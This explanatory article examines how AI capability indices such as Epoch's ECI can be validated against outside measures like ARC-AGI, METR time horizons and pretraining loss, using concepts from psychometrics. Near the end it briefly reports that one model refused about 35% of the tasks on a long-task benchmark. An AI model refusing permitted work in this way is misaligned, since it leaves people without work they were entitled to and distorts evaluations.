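# Checking an AI capability index against external benchmarks: construct validity and calibration effects

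## Capability indices and what it means to validate one

An AI capability index summarises each AI model's results on many tests as a single number. Developers, researchers and forecasters use these numbers to say which model is the most capable, how far it leads, and how fast models are improving. Nobody can observe general capability directly, so checking an index means comparing it with other evidence, such as results on tests that did not go into it. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from psychologists, who faced it earlier with intelligence and personality tests.

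### Why evaluators combine benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Other benchmarks test whether a model can fix bugs in real software, solve visual puzzles or complete multi-step office work.

Any one benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each end of that range. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better than GPT. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to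 the top that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks saturate within years of their release, and some within months. The effective ceiling can be below 100%, because some benchmarks contain a fair number of errors.

This makes it hard to track progress over long periods. A chart of the best score on one benchmark typically stays flat near zero, climbs steeply and flattens again near the top, but models may still be improving during the flat stretches. It is also hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, since evaluators have often run them on different tests. Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into an index is meant to address both problems.

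### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI developer Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which adds the company's own benchmarks. The method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper. It rests on one equation for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

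C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that halfway point.

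Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. Its predicted score on ARC-AGI is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72%. The same calculation with WeirdML's slope gives 59%. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steeper benchmark is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but it does so over a shorter range and saturates sooner.

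The exercise took all three numbers as given. In practice, nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. Evaluators have only a table of scores, and most of it is empty. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, about one in five. From these scores they had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, 255 numbers in all.

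A toy case shows why a table full of holes can be enough. Suppose that benchmarks X, Y and Z all have a slope of 0.1, so that a score of 73% puts a model about 10 points above the difficulty. Model M takes X and Y and scores 73% and 50%. Model N takes Y and Z and also scores 73% and 50%. Then M stands 10 points above X and level with Y, while N stands 10 points above Y and level with Z. It follows that N is 10 points more capable than M, and that Z is 20 points harder than X, although no model took both X and Z. The shared benchmark Y carries the whole comparison. (Which is also a weakness: if something is wrong with Y, the comparison of M and N is wrong too.)

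With real data the slopes are also unknown, the scores are noisy, and different chains of comparison give different answers, so the fit has to be a compromise. Ho and colleagues used least squares. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had standard software adjust all the numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Because the numbers are estimated together, a surprising result for one model can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which in turn shifts the estimated capability of every other model tested on it. Epoch AI accordingly warns that a model's ECI may change slightly even when its own scores have not.

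The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Capability and difficulty enter the equation only through their difference, C − D, so adding 7 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The Rosetta Stone paper set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

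The current ECI keeps the equation but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The fit allows each benchmark its own amount of noise, which is largest for scores around 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, which is sensible because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power, so if the fitted capabilities rise steadily over the years, the rise comes from the scores and not from an assumed trend.

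The boldest assumption is that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their data show some of the places where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Overall, though, the single number fits the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.81. Those scores were part of the data used for the fit, so the figure describes how well the index summarises the data it was built from, which is far from showing that it measures general capability.

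### The alternative: a weighted average

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average them, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the total. Within coding, for example, 15 of the 25 points come from FrontierCode 2.0, which marks changes to open-source software, and 10 from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks. One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head results, as in chess. To put this rating on the same scale as the other scores, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

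Anyone can reproduce the last step of the index calculation, which averages four category scores. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the official index score is 26.0. Rounding accounts for small differences like this, as does the company's practice of freezing the Elo rating used in the index.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has several advantages. Its weights are public, it averages scores without a statistical model, and Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, whereas Epoch AI mixes its own test runs with outside results whose set-ups vary. But a plain average is comparable across models only if they have all taken the same tests, and it cannot adjust for saturation, so the makers have to replace saturated tests. When version 4.0 of the index came out, *Independent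 AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported that it had replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered with less familiar ones, and that GPT-5.2 led the new ranking with 51. That score and Mistral Large 4's 26.0 are averages over different tests, so the difference between them has no meaning. The ECI can keep an old, easy benchmark by giving it a low difficulty, and still use it to help place old models.

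The weights in an average reflect somebody's judgement about what matters. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for individual professions, each weighted by how often capabilities appear in the field's real work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. The ECI also depends on judgement, though its lack of explicit weights can make it look more objective than it is. As Ho and colleagues point out, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, and choosing which benchmarks to collect is also a judgement.

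A less visible difference is how much each percentage point counts. Suppose three models score 75%, 85% and 95% on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI. In an average, the two steps between them count equally, at 10 percentage points each. Solving the ECI equation for capability gives 3.0 ECI points for the step from 75% to 85% and 5.8 for the step from 85% to 95%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but on the ECI the second improvement is almost twice as large as the first.

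Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, argue that evaluators cannot say whether averaging or the ECI equation is right until they say what capability is supposed to be. Averaging fits what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. The ECI equation comes from item response theory, which treats ability as a hidden quantity that produces the scores. Under this theory, two test-takers with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions. (The ECI applies the theory to whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable.) Jo and Wilson do not think that either theory is better in general. The choice between them affects the estimate of how much AI has improved, and because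 the scores alone do not determine which to use, evaluators also need evidence from outside the index.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists want a test to be both reliable and valid. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. It treats the two as regions on one continuum, along which the independence of the methods varies. For a capability index, running the same models through the same benchmarks again would test reliability. Splitting the benchmarks into two halves and computing an index from each would still mostly test reliability, but would move a little towards validity because the tasks differ.

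A measure can be highly reliable and still not measure what it is meant to. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Such an agent would presumably score 38% on every repetition, so its score is highly reliable even though it does not measure skill at booking flights.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) examined what it takes for a test score to measure what it is meant to measure. The paper started from two established kinds of evidence. Criterion evidence is a correlation between the test and some outcome that the tester cares about for its own sake. For example, a block test may predict how well applicants will do a job, even if the employer has no interest in their skill with blocks. Psychologists call this predictive validity if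 the outcome comes later than the test, and concurrent validity if the two come at about the same time. Content evidence shows that the tasks on the test are a fair sample of some defined universe of tasks.

Each of these needs a standard that everyone accepts, either an outcome or a universe of tasks, and general capability in AI has neither. No one has listed all the tasks to sample from, and the obvious outcomes, such as revenue or working hours saved, also depend on prices, marketing and much else. Cronbach and Meehl had the same difficulty with traits like anxiety, and proposed construct validation. A construct is a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after.

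The procedure is easiest to see in their invented example. Suppose test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This needs no interpretation as a fact about sweating, but it does not prove that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. So the investigator collects more facts. Test X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly people's thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which would be unexpected if it measured ambition. No single result is conclusive, but together they make the anxiety interpretation hard to avoid.

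The positive correlations in this example are convergent evidence, which is agreement between measures meant to capture the same thing. The negligible ones are discriminant evidence, which is weak or no agreement between measures meant to capture different things. Campbell and Fiske, who introduced the two terms, insisted on having both kinds of evidence and illustrated why with a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness were mostly higher, from 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave little reason to treat what the test measured as a separate trait.

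Besides the general ECI, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If models' mathematics scores always matched their general scores, the separate mathematics index would add no information. A high correlation between the two would also be weak evidence that either is valid, because the general index includes all the mathematics benchmarks, which makes some agreement inevitable. Checking an index therefore requires external benchmarks, meaning tests that were not used to build it.

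An outside measure need not be better than the index to be useful. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the history of the thermometer. People first valued the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold to the touch. They then found that different observers got the same reading and that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually, kinetic theory could explain why mercury expands with heat. By then the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard, and nobody would have corrected a reading because it disagreed with how something felt. A capability index could in principle come to be trusted over any single benchmark in the same way, but it would need comparable evidence from regularities that don't depend on how it was constructed.

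Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a measure can fall short. It can be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct. Ho and colleagues suspect this of their own collection of benchmarks, which probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering economically useful work. A measure can also be contaminated, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's examples include students who do badly on a history exam because they read slowly, and students who do well because they already know the passage. Models that developers have tuned to particular benchmarks are an obvious counterpart to the students who already know the passage. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

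For that reason Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity stated as a matter of degree, not as a verdict of "valid". They show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test reflects something other than creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, they tentatively conclude that at least 36% does reflect creativity. The share therefore lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range but a more honest summary than a single coefficient.

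### Three uses of an index

"One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," Cronbach and Meehl wrote. Messick later built on this, arguing that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions that people base on them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that evidence for one interpretation of a score does not automatically support a use based on that interpretation. So it makes little sense to ask whether the ECI is valid without specifying the interpretation or use. It may be a good guide to which general-purpose model is stronger but a bad guide for a company that needs one narrow job done, because, as Epoch AI notes, highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

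People who write about AI progress mostly use capability indices to rank models, to say how far apart two models are, and to say how fast AI is progressing.

Ranking is the least demanding use of an index, since it requires only that a higher index go with higher capability, however uneven the spacing of the numbers. Ho and colleagues offer modest evidence for this use: their rankings broadly match the experience of people who work with the models, with GPT-5 above o3, as most users would expect. But the data may not support every position in a ranking. The top ten models in their study lay within about 0.2 units of one another, on a scale where the best models gained around 0.55 units a year. An outside measure that confirmed the order of models released several years apart would not help determine the order of those ten.

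A claim about the size of a gap also requires the spacing to be right. On the same scale, GPT-4 stands at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so Ho and colleagues describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. If every distance above 2.16 were doubled, the models would stay in the same order, but o1-mini would be only a little over a third of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. We therefore cannot use evidence about order to choose between the two scales.

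Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. In the equation, ten more points multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark (the share it gets right divided by the share it gets wrong) by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 8.2 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. However, this regularity comes from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it was simple and roughly matched how benchmark scores behave. Showing that equal numbers of points stand for equal amounts of anything else requires a second measure on which gaps between models grow in proportion to their gaps on the index. Epoch AI mentions one candidate, the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. When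 the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If this held for weak and strong models alike, claims about gaps between models would have real support, at least for the kind of task that METR uses. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

A rate of progress is a gap in scores divided by the time it took, and people usually want to know whether the rate has changed. Epoch AI regards the slope of the ECI over time as meaningless in absolute terms but reads a relative change in slope as faster or slower progress. Ho and colleagues compared slopes for the best models of each period and found a break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of about 1.95. The choice of unit does not affect this ratio, since doubling every score would double both slopes, but uneven spacing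 along the scale can change it a great deal. If a unit above the level that models had reached in April 2024 stood for only half as much capability as a unit below it, the true ratio would be about 0.98, and there would have been no acceleration. Every ranking would stay the same, and so would the relative size of any two gaps on the same side of that level.

This is a particular concern with AI models because old benchmarks saturate, so recent models are placed on the index largely by their scores on newer and harder tests than those used to place older models. The slopes before and after the break therefore rest on partly different sets of tests. If the index's unit changes in size between those sets, the result looks exactly like a change in the pace of progress. An outside measure can help rule that out only if it covers models from both periods and can still separate the best of them.

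## Choosing an outside measure to compare with

Besides covering the right models, an outside measure should meet five conditions. The index should not include its scores, developers should not have trained their models for it, and someone other than the developers should run it. Its format should differ from that of the index's own benchmarks, and it should still give different scores to models of different strength. Very few measures meet all five, and one that does may fail two of them a year later.

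### Why each condition matters

An index correlates with the benchmarks it is built from partly because it contains them. For example, if ten benchmarks are uncorrelated and their scores vary equally, their plain average doesn't measure any ability, yet it correlates with each benchmark at 1/√10, or about 0.32, because each makes up a tenth of it. To remove this effect, an evaluator has to refit the index without the benchmark being compared or any closely related ones. Outsiders can do that only if they have the underlying scores.

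Training a model on one kind of puzzle can raise its score on those puzzles without improving anything else. If developers prepare their models for both the outside measure and the index's inputs, the two numbers will rise together for a reason that has little to do with general capability.

A developer that tests its own model can choose the settings, repeat the run and decide whether to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, and it tries to offset this bias with its own runs and with leaderboards that publish results whether good or bad. When the outside measure is a single benchmark, there are no other scores to offset the bias.

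Campbell and Fiske's case for using methods as different as possible applies to format. If the index and the outside measure both use multiple-choice questions, a model that is good at eliminating wrong options will do well on both. The outside measure also needs enough range, because a saturated measure cannot separate strong models. The 10% to 90% band that Epoch AI uses for the ECI is a sensible guide here too.

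It is hard for an outside measure to meet all these conditions for long. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A good outside measure has much the same qualities, so it is likely to become an input sooner or later, and a target for training as well. Some tests are safe from becoming inputs. Epoch AI leaves out leaderboards that use Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1.

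### How ARC-AGI works

The ARC-AGI puzzles look like a strong candidate. Their designers wanted to test how well a system learns something new when its existing knowledge helps little. A nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs the official tests.

François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, published version 1 in 2019. Each task typically has two to five pairs of coloured grids, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved. People need about 30 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's yearly competition, says two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of version 1.

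Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per task. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

Version 3 came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. As *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains, nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to find out by trying what these actions do and what finishes a level. The scoring rewards economy. If a model finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline (roughly the median among people who finished it) is *h*, then

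level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A further cap prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level. A model finishes level 1 in 10 actions and levels 2 and 3 in 20 each, then gets stuck on level 4. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25) / 15, or 15%. If it had needed only 10 actions on levels 2 and 3, it would have scored 40% without finishing another level. A gain on version 3 can therefore come from finishing more levels or from using fewer actions. Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score until the model reaches human efficiency.

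### What the hidden puzzles protect against

ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and keeps the rest secret. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set. Running these tests sends the puzzles to the developers' servers, so ARC Prize requires the developers to agree not to retain any data. It acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time. It reserves the fully private set for its competition and gives very few people access to it.

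This arrangement makes it hard for a model to memorise the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do so. The developer has a model invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, little in them will be new to the model after training on millions of these puzzles.

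The foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material, but the colour code does not show how much of the model's score was due to that.

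For version 3, the designers made the hidden games "out of distribution", or systematically different from the public ones. The hidden games are harder and more varied, and they share few mechanics with the public set. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

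The hidden games are out of distribution relative to the 25 public games, but not necessarily relative to a model's training data, which only its developer knows. All the games share the same grid, controls and level structure, so a developer could build hundreds of its own games in that format to train on.

ARC Prize watches for overfitting by comparing public with semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private set may have become exposed. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder to begin with, and the foundation's own documents conflict on this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier, whereas ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better.

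### Where ARC-AGI is not independent

ARC-AGI fails the first condition for the ECI because it is one of the benchmarks behind the index, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Any agreement between the two is therefore partly due to ARC-AGI scores helping to determine the ECI. A later version of ARC-AGI may still be usable, but Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, so an evaluator has to check which ones went into the ECI scores being compared.

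There is also direct evidence that a developer trained on benchmark data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its test results, at first stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 data used in training was the public training set. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that it had used both the public training set and the public test set, reshuffled. In the same correction, it replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with ARC Prize's scores on the semi-private set. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic says it did no specific training.

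The 80.0% is still accurate, since Anthropic did not train on the semi-private puzzles. But Opus 4.5 had practised on hundreds of puzzles of the same kind, an advantage that a model from another developer may lack. If Opus 4.5 scores higher on version 1 than its index value would predict, the index may have underrated it, or the practice may have raised its score. We cannot tell which from version 1. Version 2 is somewhat better evidence, although it shares the format that the model had practised.

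The same question came up with ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format had become public. It also reported results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in an unusual way.

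Ning thought this pattern fitted training on games of the genre. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though smaller ones. So the direction of the 30.2% is probably right, but its size is a poor guide to how much general capability had grown, which someone needs to know to check the spacing of an index.

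### The scores of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* covers 38 models or model families dated from June 9 to November 20, 2026. Some of the more instructive entries are these:

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
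| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Version 1 no longer separates the best models. Ten of the 38 entries score exactly 98.5%, and they probably fail the same few puzzles. Among those ten, the correlation between version 1 and an index is undefined because their version 1 scores don't vary. Version 1 is still useful for older and weaker models. But if an evaluator plots version 1 and an index over time, the version 1 line will be flat from mid-2026 on, and the index will seem to exaggerate progress even if it doesn't.

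The best score on version 3 rose from 0.50% at its release in March, by Claude Opus 4.6, to 7.8% on July 9, 30.2% on July 24 and nearly 100% on September 2. GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% in November. Of the 19 entries with a version 3 score, nine are below 10%, six are above 96%, and only four are in the informative range between 10% and 90%. Version 3 can confirm that the six belong in a higher group than the nine, but it gives little information about order or distance within either group. Of the three versions, version 2 now has the most useful spread of scores, with 27 of 38 entries between 10% and 90%, though most of the strongest models are above 90% there too.

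The rise on version 3 also mixes results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

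GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% with the standard set-up, so the like-for-like comparison is with 62.7%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. On the logistic curve that the ECI uses, the step from 7.8% to 99.9% is about three times as large as the step from 7.8% to 62.7%. The leap in the listed scores between July and September therefore partly reflects a change of software.

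Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI showed that retaining reasoning and condensing history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these but notes "a potential parity issue" between developers.

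The Standard harness is more practical for a validation because its scores are more spread out. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with it, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning didn't always raise the score in the Standard harness, though, since Astra got 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at the low setting. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so I wouldn't rely much on a moderate difference between two models.

 

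The result of the comparison can depend heavily on which version is used. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, ties with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on version 1 and is 2.2 percentage points behind on version 2, but on version 3 it scores 2.55% against Sonnet's 72.44%. Versions 1 and 2 would therefore support an index that places the two models close together, while version 3 would support one that places them far apart. Evaluators need to choose the version before seeing the index, because choosing it afterwards would let them get either answer.

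GPT-5.6 scores well above Sonnet 5.5 on version 2 but far below it on version 3, which is even harder to reconcile with a single number per model. In the ECI equation, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so one capability value per model cannot reproduce both results. Either the versions measure partly different abilities, or the training or test conditions differed. ARC Prize's list does not show which harness produced which score, so none of these explanations can be ruled out.

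Some scores are missing, sometimes because of a deliberate decision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed the private puzzles. That was true at the model's release in June, but ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2, with only the version 3 score missing. (The Decoder attributes to ARC Prize a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on version 3, which is not in the list.) The retention terms may explain the remaining gap, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen has no version 3 score either, so a missing score is not evidence of a dispute. Missing scores matter most for the strongest models, because an index is hardest to check for those models.

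### METR's time horizon

The time horizon meets some of the conditions that ARC-AGI fails. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

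For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean it had an even chance on each task of that length. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 worked for that long.

METR's time horizon is a length of time, not a score between 0 and 1, so it cannot enter the ECI in its present form. METR is also not a model developer. However, its tasks are mostly software work with automatic grading, so their format is fairly similar to that of index inputs such as SWE-bench Verified. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to train for such work, even if they never see METR's private tasks.

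The time horizon's main weakness is at the top of its range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning on May 8, 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and had not yet published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The time horizon can therefore help check an index over the years up to early 2026, but it is of little use for models released since.

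Even below the limit, the uncertainty is large because there are few long tasks, which are expensive to make. Suppose a suite had ten tasks near a model's horizon and the model solved half. The standard error of that success rate would be about 16 percentage points. If success fell by 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length, an error of 16 points would shift the horizon by 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three in either direction. At Epoch AI's rough conversion of five ECI points per doubling, that is eight ECI points, or 40% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR fits all its tasks together, which reduces the error somewhat, but an index could still be wrong by several points and agree with the horizon.

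METR also revises the measure. It has moved to a larger set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its estimates. Anyone comparing an index with the time horizon should take all the horizons from one version.

### Pretraining loss and real work

Pretraining loss needs no test questions. A base model, one that has only learned to predict text, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p were always 1/8, the loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08, and raising p to 1/7 would lower the loss to about 1.95.

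Loss differs in format from every benchmark, and strong models don't bunch at a maximum score. It meets the other conditions less well. Models are pretrained to reduce loss, so the test text must not appear in the training data. Developers usually measure loss themselves, and results from two companies are comparable only if they use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

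Loss also misses what a model gains after pretraining. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models still did poorly on version 1 of the puzzles in March 2026, and the large gains came from systems that reason at length before answering. An index that captured those gains correctly would have diverged from loss. Loss is better suited to checking whether progress in one developer's base models has sped up than to checking an index of finished products.

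Measures of real work are closer to what most people want to know, and METR's results suggest that they can differ considerably from benchmarks. Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

It can be unclear which model's work a score measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway. The evaluators gave separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Without those results, a validation would have compared Fable 5's index value with the output of two models.

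Surveys of users avoid the artificiality of set tasks. When Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of research ability, the company also asked 18 of its heaviest internal users whether the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. All 18 thought it could not. The result was useful for Anthropic's decision but is nearly useless for validating an index, because every weaker model would presumably have received the same 18 answers. A question about hours saved on particular tasks would be more likely to distinguish one model from the next, though having the developer run the survey would remain a separate problem.

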